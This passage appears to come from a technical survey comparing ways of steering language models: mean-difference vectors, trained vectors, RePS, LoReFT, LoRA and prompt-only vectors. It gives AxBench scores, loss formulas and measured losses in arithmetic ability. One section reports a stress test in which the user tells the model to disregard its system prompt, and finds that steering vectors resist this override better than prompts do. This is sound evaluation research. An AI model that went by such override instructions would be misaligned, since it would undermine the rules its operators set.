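| Mean difference | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

The mean difference still did much worse than ReFT-r1. The two losses sum to 0.525 for each method, so both did the same total damage to the answers, but ReFT-r1 added more than twice as much of the concept. Mismatched instructions can't be the main reason for ReFT-r1's lead, at least at this site.

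The experiment may still have put the mean difference at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues chose one steering factor per method and used it for every concept. If the best strength varies more between concepts for a mean-difference vector than for a trained one, a shared factor would lower its score more. They also chose the factors on the same instructions they used for scoring, but they did this for every method with an adjustable strength.

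SSV had an overall score of 0.001 at this same site in AxBench, but in this table it added slightly more of the concept than ReFT-r1 and over twice as much as the mean difference. A plain trained vector can therefore steer, and the low AxBench score must be due to how Wu and colleagues trained or scaled theirs. However, SSV reduced both relevance and fluency more than ReFT-r1 did. ReFT-r1's extra components may help limit side effects, but this evidence is only suggestive because it covers 50 concepts at one layer.

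### What kind of concepts, and who judges them

Autoencoder labels describe the texts that activate a feature, and for many features these texts share a particular word or group of words. AxBench's concepts seem to be largely tied to particular words in this way, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, close to the best methods. A steering vector can do well on such a concept by making a few words more likely. Changing how a model reasons, or whether it is honest, might require something other than making certain words more likely, and AxBench gives little evidence about which method would be best for those changes.

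AxBench also treats each concept as either present or absent, but many concepts have several values. In *MAxBench* (2026), Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues tested six such concepts, including animals, countries and days of the week. A good representation of "animals" should make the model mention only animals and should cover many different ones. The researchers compared ten methods on four models by drawing points from each method's direction or subspace and moving the hidden state towards them.

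Subspaces centred on the average hidden state of the concept's examples steered more reliably, and covered more values, than single directions from a mean difference or ReFT-r1. Most of the advantage came from the centre rather than the choice of directions in the subspace. The centre was a plain average of positive examples, not a difference between the means of two sets. No method consistently beat prompting.

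The judge is another source of error. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it had given a concept score of 0 to several answers on a topic close to the label, and to some that matched the label fully. A single 0 makes the overall score 0, even if the answer is otherwise perfect. In a small trial with Danish students, people tended to give somewhat higher ratings than the language model, but there was no clear sign that the model's ratings were biased towards one steering method over another. Errors that affect all methods alike would lower the scores without changing the ranking.

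### Sparse autoencoders in later tests

Wu and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were not competitive, with an average steering score of 0.165. Several groups have since tested this claim. Their results also matter for learned directions and mean differences, because they show how much a score can change with the set-up.

Arad and colleagues kept only the autoencoder features with high output scores. With the strictest filter, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. This would put autoencoders ahead of ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and not far behind it at layer 20.

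Arad and colleagues already got 0.293 and 0.387 without any filtering, so part of the gain doesn't come from the filter. They used a different judge, took their instructions from other datasets and tried much larger steering factors. They suggest that the instructions or an unstable judge could explain the difference.

Another likely cause is the order in which Arad and colleagues averaged the scores. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's concept, instruction and fluency scores, then averages the results over all answers. Arad and colleagues first averaged each of the three scores over the five answers, then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer is all about hair and ignores the question, scoring 2, 0 and 2, and another answers the question without mentioning hair, scoring 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's rule gives both answers 0. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic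 mean of 1.2, although neither answer did what the user wanted. Averaging first never gives a lower score than AxBench's rule and often gives a higher one.

The filter also changes which concepts are averaged, because it removes features with low output scores. The scores for ReFT-r1 and the mean difference cover all 500 concepts. *From Input to Output* (2026) handles this better by plotting the steering score against the share of concepts that a filter keeps. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, its own filter gave a 30.5% larger area under this curve than the output-score filter, and a 23.2% improvement over no filter. If both percentages refer to the same area, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter on this model.

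Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They matched autoencoder features with the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They then chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Removing the output score from their selection made only a modest difference, so they argue that label quality matters more than filtering by that score.

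Simple tags like "baseball" also raised the scores for prompting, which still scored higher than steering. Some of the improvement in steering must therefore come from the concepts being easier. But a test of 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels gave results close to those in AxBench, so this version of the test didn't give higher scores in general.

None of these groups reran the mean difference or ReFT-r1 under their own conditions. Arad and colleagues, for example, compared their new scores with the old ones from AxBench. Changes in the judge, the instructions and the averaging alone multiplied an autoencoder's score by 1.5 at one layer and by 2.8 at another, which is as large as the gap between ReFT-r1 and the mean difference. Scores from different runs therefore can't be used to rank the methods. The evidence that a learned direction beats an averaged one is stronger,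 because AxBench and Yang and colleagues both tested the two side by side and found the learned direction well ahead.

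## The same training objective at rank one and rank four

AxBench did not show how much of LoReFT's lead over ReFT-r1 came from its higher rank. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) came closer to an answer in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, where they trained a single vector, a rank-four LoRA and a rank-four LoReFT with the same losses. At a well-chosen layer, the vector did about as well as LoReFT on a small model and better on larger ones. On the largest model, LoReFT's score was only a third of the vector's, but its training settings there were probably unsuitable.

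### Three edits, one set of examples

Wu and colleagues started from AxBench's 72 positive examples per concept and added a neutral answer to each example's instruction. For the concept of biochemical compounds, one instruction is to explain what a fixed asset is in finance. The positive example's answer compares fixed assets to proteins and enzymes, while the neutral answer just defines the term.

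The vector edit is h → h + αw at one layer, for every token in the prompt and the answer. LoReFT acts at four layers, on the first five and last five tokens of the prompt. LoRA also covers four layers, but it changes weights, so it affects every token. Both rank-four edits get a steering factor too, which multiplies the whole change. For LoReFT this gives

h → h + αRᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The three edits therefore still differ in the layers and tokens they are applied to and in their dependence on the input, as well as in rank. On Gemma-2-2B, LoReFT also has 73,744 parameters, about 32 times as many as the vector, though both are fitted to the same 72 pairs.

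### BiPO and the reference model

The simplest of the three losses is the language-modelling loss from earlier sections, which raises the probability of the concept answer and does not use the neutral one. The other two are preference losses, which compare the concept answer with the neutral one.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the older method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* because they were dissatisfied with mean-difference vectors. The version they examined takes multiple-choice questions, appends the letter of an answer, and averages the hidden states at that letter. In one example, someone finds buried gold and wonders whether to keep it quietly. Cao and colleagues appended the letter for keeping it and added the mean-difference vector for wealth-seeking, but the Llama-2 chat model went on to recommend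 honesty. The hidden state at the letter was evidently a poor predictor of how the model would continue, so they trained a vector on complete answers instead.

Let yᶜ be the concept answer and y the neutral one. Write p₀ for the unedited model's probabilities and p₊ for the probabilities with the vector in place. BiPO first measures how far the vector has shifted the balance between the two answers:

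Δ = log [p₊(yᶜ)/p₀(yᶜ)] − log [p₊(y)/p₀(y)]

The loss is −log σ(βΔ), with β = 0.1. The unedited model is the reference, so the loss depends only on changes relative to it. BiPO also picks a sign at random at each training step. When the sign is negative, it subtracts the vector v and rewards the opposite shift, so that −v should promote the opposite behaviour.

Measuring only the change is a problem when the concept answer starts out very unlikely. Suppose both answers are 40 tokens long, and the unedited model gives the neutral one a log-probability of −20 and the concept one −120. Halfway through training, the vector has moved these to −30 and −80. Then Δ = 40 + 10 = 50 and βΔ = 5, so the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.007 and further training can reduce it very little. Yet the neutral answer is still e⁵⁰ times as probable as the concept answer.

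Wu and colleagues suspect that BiPO's failures have a similar cause. The unedited model would hardly ever write an answer about fixed assets that keeps mentioning enzymes, so a loss that keeps the edited model close to the unedited one makes such answers less likely.

### The two halves of RePS

Their replacement is Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Its positive half compares the edited model's own probabilities for the two answers, averaged per token:

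Δ₊ = B · log p₊(yᶜ)/|yᶜ| − log p₊(y)/|y|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in y, and the weight B is the larger of log p₀(y) − log p₀(yᶜ) and 1. The unedited model no longer defines the target, but it still sets the weight, which is large when the concept answer is unlikely.

In the example above, B = 100. Halfway through training, Δ₊ = 100 × (−2) + 0.75 = −199.25, so the loss −log σ(Δ₊) is still about 199, down from about 300 at the start. Training therefore continues past the point where BiPO would have stopped.

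This half of RePS also seems close to a language-modelling loss that puts more weight on the examples the model finds hardest. With B = 100, a change in the concept answer's average log-probability counts a hundred times as much as the same change in the neutral answer's. This is an inference from the formula, but it fits a later finding by Wu and colleagues that RePS and the language-modelling loss produce vectors with high cosine similarity for the same concept.

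The negative half trains the same vector for suppression. It removes the hidden state's component along w, but only if that component is positive:

h → h − max(0, wᵀh) w / ‖w‖²

With w = (2, 0, 0), the state (5, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0), while (−3, 1, 0) stays as it is. With this edit in place, the neutral answer should be the more probable one:

Δ₋ = B′ · log p₋(y)/|y| − log p₋(yᶜ)/|yᶜ|

B′ is the same weight with the two answers swapped, and it is nearly always 1 because the unedited model already assigns the neutral answer a higher probability. The full loss is −log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋). A rank-four edit has no single direction to remove, so for LoRA and LoReFT the negative half of the loss uses negative steering factors instead.

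Wu and colleagues tried leaving out the negative half but kept it because of development scores. It doesn't seem essential for adding concepts, though. Bao and colleagues used only the positive half, with a trained steering factor, and scored 0.886 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, while their rerun of full RePS averaged 0.877.

### Sampling the steering factor during training

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues trained the supervised steering vector (SSV) with a fixed factor of 1 and searched for a better factor afterwards. The RePS experiments instead use a randomly chosen factor at each training step. For the vector, the factors are the even numbers from 2 to 20 on Gemma-2 and ten times larger on Gemma-3. For LoRA and LoReFT, they range from 0.2 to 2.

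This is because a vector much shorter than the hidden state has little effect on it, and hidden states get longer from layer to layer. With the factor fixed at 1, training has to grow the vector to a useful length in small steps. In Wu and colleagues' runs, learned vectors reached a length of about 20 to 30, so a factor of 10 produces edits of length 200 to 300. The factor also multiplies the gradient that reaches w.

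Sampling likely also helps because the vector has to work at many strengths. This matches the test, where the evaluator tries 14 factors and picks one.

Without sampling, development scores varied much more across combinations of training settings. Sampling therefore seems to make good settings easier to find, but a vector trained at a fixed factor can presumably still work well. Yang and colleagues' SSV, for instance, added a good deal of the concept.

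The range of factors used in training can change the score substantially. When Bao and colleagues trained vectors on Qwen2.5-32B with factors from 60 to 600, the score was about 0.41 with the language-modelling loss and 0.56 with RePS. With factors from 20 to 200, the scores were 0.80 and 0.95.

### The scores

The table gives overall steering scores, with the mean difference from AxBench for comparison:

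| Edit | Loss | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, rank 1 | BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector, rank 1 | language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, rank 1 | RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
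| LoRA, rank 4 | BiPO | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.188 | – | – |
| LoRA, rank 4 | language modelling | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | BiPO | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.084 | – | – |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | language modelling | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |
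| Mean difference | – | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |

The 2B and 9B models are from the Gemma-2 family and the 12B and 27B models from Gemma-3. Scores are comparable only within a family because, for Gemma-3, Wu and colleagues used 100 concepts instead of 500, rewrote the training data and raised the answer limit from 128 to 768 tokens. They chose 768 because prompting did best at that length on average, and scores rose with length for almost every model they prompted. Part of the jump from 9B to 12B therefore comes from the longer answers.

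### How much the preference loss adds

At layer 20 of the 9B model, replacing the difference-of-means vector with one trained on the language-modelling loss raises the score from 0.322 to 0.788. Training with the RePS preference loss instead raises it to 0.892. The first step therefore accounts for about 82% of the total gain, and for between 80% and 91% at the other three Gemma-2 sites.

One weakness of this comparison is that nobody recomputed the mean difference on the new pairs, in which both answers respond to the same instruction. But the mean difference still performed poorly with matched pairs in Yang and colleagues' experiment, so using them here would probably not close a gap of this size.

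Factor sampling and a wider search for training settings also raised the score of a plain trained vector from SSV's 0.024 at this site to well above ReFT-r1's 0.630. At least on this measure, ReFT-r1's detector and penalty weren't necessary to reach that score.

RePS improved modestly on the language-modelling loss, beating it in 16 of the 18 comparisons in the table. Both exceptions involve LoReFT. For the vector on Gemma-3, the gains were only 0.011 and 0.041. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to their more extensive search for settings on these models, which helped every method.

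The published scores also depend on the random choice of which five of the ten instructions are used to select the steering factor. When Bao and colleagues repeated the RePS evaluation at layer 20 of the 9B model with different random splits, scores ranged from 0.831 to 0.906. The lowest is still above the language-modelling vector's 0.788, although that score comes from a single split.

The two kinds of vector fail differently when the factor is far too large. In a sample answer about drying herbs, the RePS vector produced a stream of phrases about joy and sunshine, while the language-modelling vector produced mostly commas and repeated words. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that RePS learns directions for whole sequences rather than single words. But the evidence is weak, because the judge's fluency scores followed similar trends for both vectors, and both promote similar tokens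 when projected onto the vocabulary. The language-modelling vectors were better at detecting concepts, which is another case where better detection did not mean better steering.

### Was BiPO treated fairly?

BiPO's scores are low, and the fair single-vector comparison is with SSV, because Wu and colleagues trained both with a fixed factor of 1. SSV scored between 0.001 and 0.072, and BiPO scored higher at every site. Because BiPO was trained without factor sampling, we can't tell from the table how much of the score gap between the BiPO and RePS vectors is due to that and how much is due to the reference model.

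The cause is clearer for LoReFT, which scored between 0.701 and 0.777 in AxBench with the language-modelling loss and no factor sampling, but below 0.09 with BiPO. The lack of factor sampling can't explain that gap, so the cause is either the loss itself or its interaction with the training settings.

BiPO may also suit other kinds of behaviour better than AxBench's concepts. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes BiPO vectors that make Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. A model can plausibly answer either way, so the vector doesn't have to overcome the very large difference in probability involved in an answer about enzymes and fixed assets. The vectors worked best in middle layers, as in AxBench.

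### What rank four adds

Averaged over the four Gemma-2 sites, LoReFT has the highest RePS score at 0.770, followed by the vector at 0.720 and LoRA at 0.714. These averages could give the impression that extra rank helps a little.

But LoReFT's lead comes entirely from the late sites, where the vector's score falls by 0.15 on the 2B model and by 0.27 on the 9B model. LoReFT's score holds steady there, as it did in AxBench, probably because it also edits earlier layers and not because of its rank. Whichever site's concepts it is learning, it edits layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 in the 2B model and layers 12, 20, 31 and 39 in the 9B model.

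LoReFT has no such advantage at the earlier sites, where a vector works well. On the 2B model, the RePS vector and LoReFT score about the same (0.756 and 0.758), and LoRA scores slightly higher (0.798). On the 9B model, the vector scores 0.135 higher than LoReFT and 0.261 higher than LoRA.

The vector's lead over LoReFT on the 9B model depends on the loss. With the language-modelling loss, the vector scores 0.788 and LoReFT 0.722, but LoReFT scored 0.777 with the same loss in AxBench. The two LoReFT runs differ by 0.04 to 0.07 at every Gemma-2 site, which gives an idea of how much the training settings alone can change the score. So one direction and four do about equally well here with this loss.

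Wu and colleagues also tested input-dependent steering at rank one by letting the strength vary from token to token, either as a learned function of the hidden state or as a learned choice from a short list of strengths. Neither version improved results significantly. Cai and colleagues had found that varying the strength helped at late layers when reproducing the effects of reinforcement learning, so the benefit seems to depend on the task, the layer or both. Mentioning a concept throughout an answer may not require much adjustment to the context.

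These results show that one trained direction at a good layer is hard to improve on for putting an AxBench concept into an answer, but they don't establish that the concepts themselves are one-dimensional.

### Why LoReFT falls behind on larger models

LoReFT trained with RePS scores 0.651 on Gemma-3 12B and 0.436 on Gemma-3 27B, against 1.230 and 1.269 for the vector. Wu and colleagues call this an almost catastrophic failure. They suggest that a more thorough search for training settings would raise the scores of both rank-four edits, and that larger or better training sets could also help.

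Their description of the search supports the explanation about settings. They planned equal budgets for all methods, with 168 runs each on Gemma-3. For the vector, this covers 24 combinations of settings at each of seven layers, but the grid they list for LoRA and LoReFT has only 24 combinations in total, all with the same four layers. They also note that the rank-four edits needed lower learning rates on Gemma-3, between 0.001 and 0.01, but the final LoReFT settings they report for the 12B model include a rate of 0.04.

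They report no LoReFT settings for the 27B model. They say they left LoReFT out of that benchmark because reasonable performance would have taken an impractical number of runs, but their results include scores for it. These scores also vary greatly with the loss, from 0.129 with language modelling to 0.436 with RePS. Luo and colleagues saw LoReFT go from useless to good on another task when they cut the learning rate to a third of its original value, so a bad setting could easily produce numbers like these. The 27B result is therefore very weak evidence against higher rank.

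Even LoRA might have done better with a lower learning rate, because its best rate with RePS on the 27B model was 0.001, the lowest in the grid.

Which tokens LoReFT edits may also be a cause, though Wu and colleagues don't propose this. LoReFT edits ten prompt tokens, and the answers on Gemma-3 can be six times as long as before. The language-modelling rows fit this explanation rather well. Between the 9B model at layer 20 and the 12B model, prompting, the vector and LoRA all gain about 0.4, whereas LoReFT goes from 0.72 to 0.71. A fading effect in longer answers would produce this pattern, but the model family and the training data also changed.

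But fading can't account for everything. The length limit is the same for the 12B and 27B models, yet LoReFT's score drops sharply between them. LoRA acts on every generated token and still trails the RePS vector by 0.28 on the 12B model and 0.29 on the 27B model. Large models also respond to edits of the prompt. Bao and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B by adding a trained vector to four prompt tokens and scored 1.049 with the language-modelling loss, compared with 0.798 for a vector on all tokens. Their answers stopped at 128 tokens, so this doesn't rule out fading in longer ones.

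LoRA and LoReFT also both spread their edits over four layers. The extra layers could do harm if each edit disturbs the input to the next, or if errors from several layers add up. But the four layers include the one where the vector worked best, and LoReFT can leave the other three unchanged, so any harm from the extra layers would come from poorly trained edits.

Bao and colleagues offer overfitting as another explanation. In their tests on Gemma-2-2B, even a rank-one ReFT edit could learn to add the concept to answers for its 72 training instructions and then fail on new ones. They suggest that a rank-four edit picks up accidental patterns in the examples when one direction is enough for the task. This is plausible with so many parameters and so little data. However, LoReFT did at least as well as the vector on the same model, so overfitting is not inevitable and may again depend on the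 settings.

Poor settings are the best supported of these explanations, particularly for the 27B model. Fading may also contribute on both Gemma-3 models. A clean test of rank would therefore need a separate search for settings at each rank.

### Suppressing a concept

Prompting beats the vector everywhere in the table except at layer 10 of the 2B model, and saving computation is a weak reason to use vectors. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) calculates that a 400-token steering prompt adds well under 1% to the computation once the context reaches a few thousand tokens. It presents suppression, where the aim is to keep a concept out of the answer, as a better reason to use vectors.

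Wu and colleagues tested concept suppression only with rank-one vectors, so their results don't show how rank affects it. They used a language model to rewrite AlpacaEval instructions so that they asked for the concept. They then tried to suppress the concept either with a system prompt instructing the model to avoid it or with a vector edit that used a negative steering factor. The negative factor subtracts a multiple of w, whereas RePS training only removes the component along w. The score is the usual harmonic mean, with 2 − C in place of the concept score C.

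On AxBench's concepts, prompting scored highest at every site, from 1.258 to 1.447, while the vectors scored from 0.834 to 1.211. RePS and the language-modelling loss scored about the same on Gemma-2, even though only RePS trains for suppression. On Gemma-3, RePS scored about 0.1 higher.

The picture changes when the user explicitly tells the model to disregard the system prompt. For this test, Wu and colleagues used 20 rules about form, such as writing only in capital letters or only in Spanish, and checked them with short programs instead of a language model. The task was to stop the model from following the rule. The table gives suppression scores on Gemma-3, with the system prompt in front of the user's message:

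| Method | Concepts, 12B | Concepts, 27B | Rules, 12B | Rules, 27B | Rules with contradiction, 12B | Rules with contradiction, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.297 | 1.258 | 0.769 | 0.774 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Vector, language modelling | 0.912 | 0.940 | 1.041 | 0.969 | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.035 | 1.031 | 1.104 | 0.960 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

On the 27B model, the contradiction lowers prompting's score by 64% and the RePS vector's by 24%. Wu and colleagues point out that models that are better at following instructions also more readily follow an instruction to ignore the system prompt. The vector doesn't depend on the model accepting an instruction, so its score falls less.

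The vectors already did better than prompting on these rules in the ordinary version, so the contradiction doesn't explain all of their advantage. Part of that advantage may come from the steering factors, which Wu and colleagues selected on the ordinary rule test.

On the smaller models, the result depends on the layer. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the RePS vector scored 0.952 under contradiction, compared with 0.561 for prompting, but at layer 31 the vector scored only 0.518. The vectors also suppressed some rules much more easily than others. They worked well against emojis, exclamation marks and answers in a particular language, which the model wouldn't normally produce, but poorly against the past tense, the passive voice and blank lines between paragraphs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs. If the model's ordinary answers already have the feature, the two answers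 in a pair hardly differ in it, so they provide little signal for training the vector.

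## Where the edit is applied and what it costs in general ability

Wu and colleagues compared a one-direction vector applied to every token with a four-direction LoReFT edit applied to ten prompt tokens, so their comparison can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of where the edit is applied. Bao and colleagues tested the effect of place more directly by training a single vector that acts on only four prompt tokens. On AxBench, it scored slightly higher than the same kind of vector applied to every token, and it damaged the model's arithmetic far less. A steering prompt damaged arithmetic even less. Another method, Distributed Sparse Interventions, starts from a mean difference and changes which parts of the model the edit acts on.

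### One vector on four prompt tokens

Bao and colleagues' method, Prompt-Only Steering Vectors (PrOSV), applies the usual steering-vector edit, h → h + αv at one layer, but only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. They took the idea of editing a few tokens at each end from LoReFT. On Gemma, these four tokens belong to the chat format, so the edit isn't applied to the user's own words.

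Attention allows such a small edit to influence a whole answer. At every layer, each token's hidden state produces a query q, a key k and a value, all vectors of length m. For token i, each earlier token j has the score qᵢ·kⱼ/√m, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. The attention output for token i is the weighted average of the values.

A token's keys and values don't change once the model has processed it, so the model stores them and reuses them for every new token. Editing a prompt token at layer 10 changes its stored keys and values in all later layers. The model then uses the changed entries to compute every generated token, although it doesn't edit those tokens directly. Editing the last prompt token also affects the answer more directly, because the model predicts the answer's first token from that prompt token's hidden state.

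Bao and colleagues chose the four positions by training separate vectors for different placements. The table shows the best overall score and the best concept score for each placement, averaged over ten concepts:

| Edited tokens | 2B, overall | 2B, concept | 9B, overall | 9B, concept | 32B, overall | 32B, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
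| Whole prompt | 0.54 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| First four | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Last four | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.33 |

(The 2B and 9B models are Gemma-2 and the 32B model is Qwen2.5.)

Editing the whole prompt adds more of the concept than editing both the prompt and the answer, so a vector doesn't have to act on generated tokens to change the answer. But editing the whole prompt gives the lowest overall scores, because the answers follow the instruction less well. Editing four tokens is enough for a good balance between adding the concept and following the instruction, at least in these short prompts. They average between 13 and 21 tokens, so the edit still covers a fifth to a third of the prompt.

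### Training the factor and the direction together

With RePS and its sampled factors, someone still has to choose α for each concept by generating answers at 14 strengths. Bao and colleagues train α along with v instead. It may seem that this can't matter, since only the product αv reaches the model. It does matter for training, because a step that changes the factor by Δα and the direction by Δv changes the edit by

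Δα v + α Δv + Δα Δv

The learning rates for α and v set the size of these terms. Training becomes unstable if the terms are too large and makes no progress if they are too small. Bao and colleagues worked out how to keep all three at a steady size as the hidden state gets longer. Their optimizer, Adam, rescales gradients so that each parameter moves by roughly its learning rate at every step. The last term is therefore about as large as the product of the two learning rates. This product has to stay constant, so a higher learning rate for α requires a proportionally lower one for v. The starting values of α and v also have to be no larger than the scale of their learning rates.

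In practice, the entries of v start at around 1/√d and α starts at around √d, each multiplied by a constant. For Gemma-2-2B, √d is 48, so with both constants at 1, α starts at 48, the entries of v at about 1/48, and the entries of αv at about 1. In a model with hidden states four times as long, α would start at 96 and the entries of v at about 1/96, so the entries of αv would still start at about 1.

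Although the rule makes the search easier, the theory doesn't supply the constants, so Bao and colleagues still had to search for them separately for each model, loss and placement, using three concepts. The best learning rate for α ranged from 0.01 to 20. They estimate that the search can take up to 768 more training runs than factor sampling needs, but that it saves runs overall after about 55 concepts because no concept needs its own search for α.

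Training α also avoids a source of error in AxBench's usual procedure, which chooses the factor on five instructions and scores the vector on the other five. On Qwen2.5-32B, a RePS vector scored 0.947 this way and 1.138 when the factor was chosen on the test instructions themselves. Some of that increase is luck, but it suggests that five instructions often lead to a poor choice of factor.

### AxBench scores

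The full test used 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. In the table, "Preference" means RePS for the vectors with sampled factors and only the positive half of RePS for the vectors with trained factors.

| Method | Loss | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Full-sequence vector, sampled factor | language modelling | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
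| Full-sequence vector, trained factor | language modelling | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| PrOSV | language modelling | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Full-sequence vector, sampled factor | preference | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Full-sequence vector, trained factor | preference | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| PrOSV | preference | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| LoReFT | language modelling | 0.701 | 0.777 | – |
| Mean difference | – | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |

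PrOSV and the full-sequence vector with a trained factor differ mainly in which tokens they edit. Restricting the edit to four tokens raises the score by 0.02 to 0.04 on the Gemma models and by 0.12 to 0.13 on Qwen. With the language-modelling loss, PrOSV beats the older full-sequence vector on Qwen by 0.251, but almost half of that gain comes from training the factor.

Preference-trained PrOSV beats prompting by 0.105 on the smallest model and trails it by 0.170 on the 9B model. Its lead of 0.042 on Qwen is too small to mean much because scores vary widely between concepts. With 100 concepts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.04, assuming the two sets of scores are independent.

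Bao and colleagues copied several of the Gemma baselines from earlier papers. The scores for prompting, LoReFT and the mean difference come from AxBench, and those for the vectors with sampled factors come from the RePS experiments. Their own run of prompting on the 9B model gave 1.079, close to the copied score, and their rerun of RePS also came close.

The PrOSV paper copied LoReFT's scores instead of rerunning it, and those scores may understate LoReFT. Wu and colleagues' LoReFT reached 0.758 on the 2B model with factor sampling and the preference loss, which cuts PrOSV's lead there from 0.102 to 0.045. On the 9B model, LoReFT's best score at this site is still 0.777, which is 0.128 behind PrOSV. So one fixed direction applied to a few prompt tokens at one layer can do at least as well on this task as a rank-four edit applied to ten prompt tokens at four layers.

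### The cost in arithmetic and general knowledge

To measure side effects, Bao and colleagues gave the steered models two short benchmarks. tinyGSM8K is a reduced version of the GSM8K word problems, and tinyMMLU is a reduced version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The models had to answer while an edit or a prompt steered them towards an unrelated concept. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 50 concepts, with preference-trained vectors:

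| Method | tinyGSM8K, 2B | tinyGSM8K, 9B | tinyGSM8K, 32B | tinyMMLU, 2B | tinyMMLU, 9B | tinyMMLU, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 54.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 | 53.7 | 62.1 | 63.8 |
| PrOSV | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 | 51.3 | 56.2 | 59.2 |
| Full-sequence vector | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| Full-sequence vector, half the factor | 28.4 | 59.1 | 77.6 | 49.5 | 67.7 | 62.1 |

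The full-sequence vector almost eliminates the ability to solve word problems in all three models. Gemma-2-9B's score falls from 93.0% to 4.2% with this vector, to 66.8% with PrOSV, and to 88.6% with a steering prompt. The losses on tinyMMLU are smaller, perhaps because a multiple-choice question doesn't require a long series of correct steps.

With the language-modelling loss, the 9B model solved 8.6% of the word problems under a full-sequence vector and 68.4% under PrOSV, so the preference loss isn't responsible for most of the difference.

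The scoring rule exaggerates some of the losses. When the concept was about code, a model sometimes wrote a correct Python program without stating the result, and Bao and colleagues marked the answer wrong. About a quarter of AxBench's concepts are about code, so the rule could explain much of PrOSV's loss but not a fall to 4.2%. The same rule applied to prompting, which lost only 4.4 points on the 9B model.

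Halving the factor of a full-sequence vector restores much of the lost ability, and on tinyMMLU the larger models then do better than with PrOSV. A fair comparison therefore has to match steering strength too. Bao and colleagues give steering scores at reduced factors for a harder test, in which the user's request also tells the model to avoid the concept. At comparable strength in this test, PrOSV, which edits four prompt tokens, does much less harm to arithmetic than a full-sequence vector. On Qwen, a full-sequence vector at 80% of its factor scored 0.716 in the test, and the model solved 25.9% of the word problems. PrOSV scored 0.775, and the model solved 79.2%. On the 9B model, the full-sequence vector scored 0.512 with 20.8% of the problems solved, and PrOSV scored 0.601 with 66.8% solved.

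At its full factor, the full-sequence vector was the hardest to override, scoring 0.847 on the 9B model and 0.925 on Qwen, compared with 0.080 and 0.125 for prompting. Someone who expects users to try to override the steering may accept a loss of general ability that would not otherwise be worthwhile.

### Why the fluency score misses the loss

AxBench's judge doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so a wrong calculation in good English can get full marks. The benchmark's answers are also short responses to everyday requests, and few of them depend on a long chain of exact steps.

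Bao and colleagues had the judge score the answers to the word problems too, which shows how far fluency and accuracy can diverge. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-32B with preference-trained vectors:

| Method | Correct answers | Fluency | Instruction | Concept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 93.4% | 1.273 | 1.954 | 1.551 | 1.472 |
| PrOSV | 79.2% | 1.313 | 1.923 | 1.023 | 1.077 |
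| Full-sequence vector | 6.9% | 1.232 | 1.124 | 1.276 | 0.903 |

Fluency is nearly the same for all three models, although one solves 93% of the problems and another solves 7%. The instruction score does fall for the full-sequence vector, so AxBench detects some of the damage.

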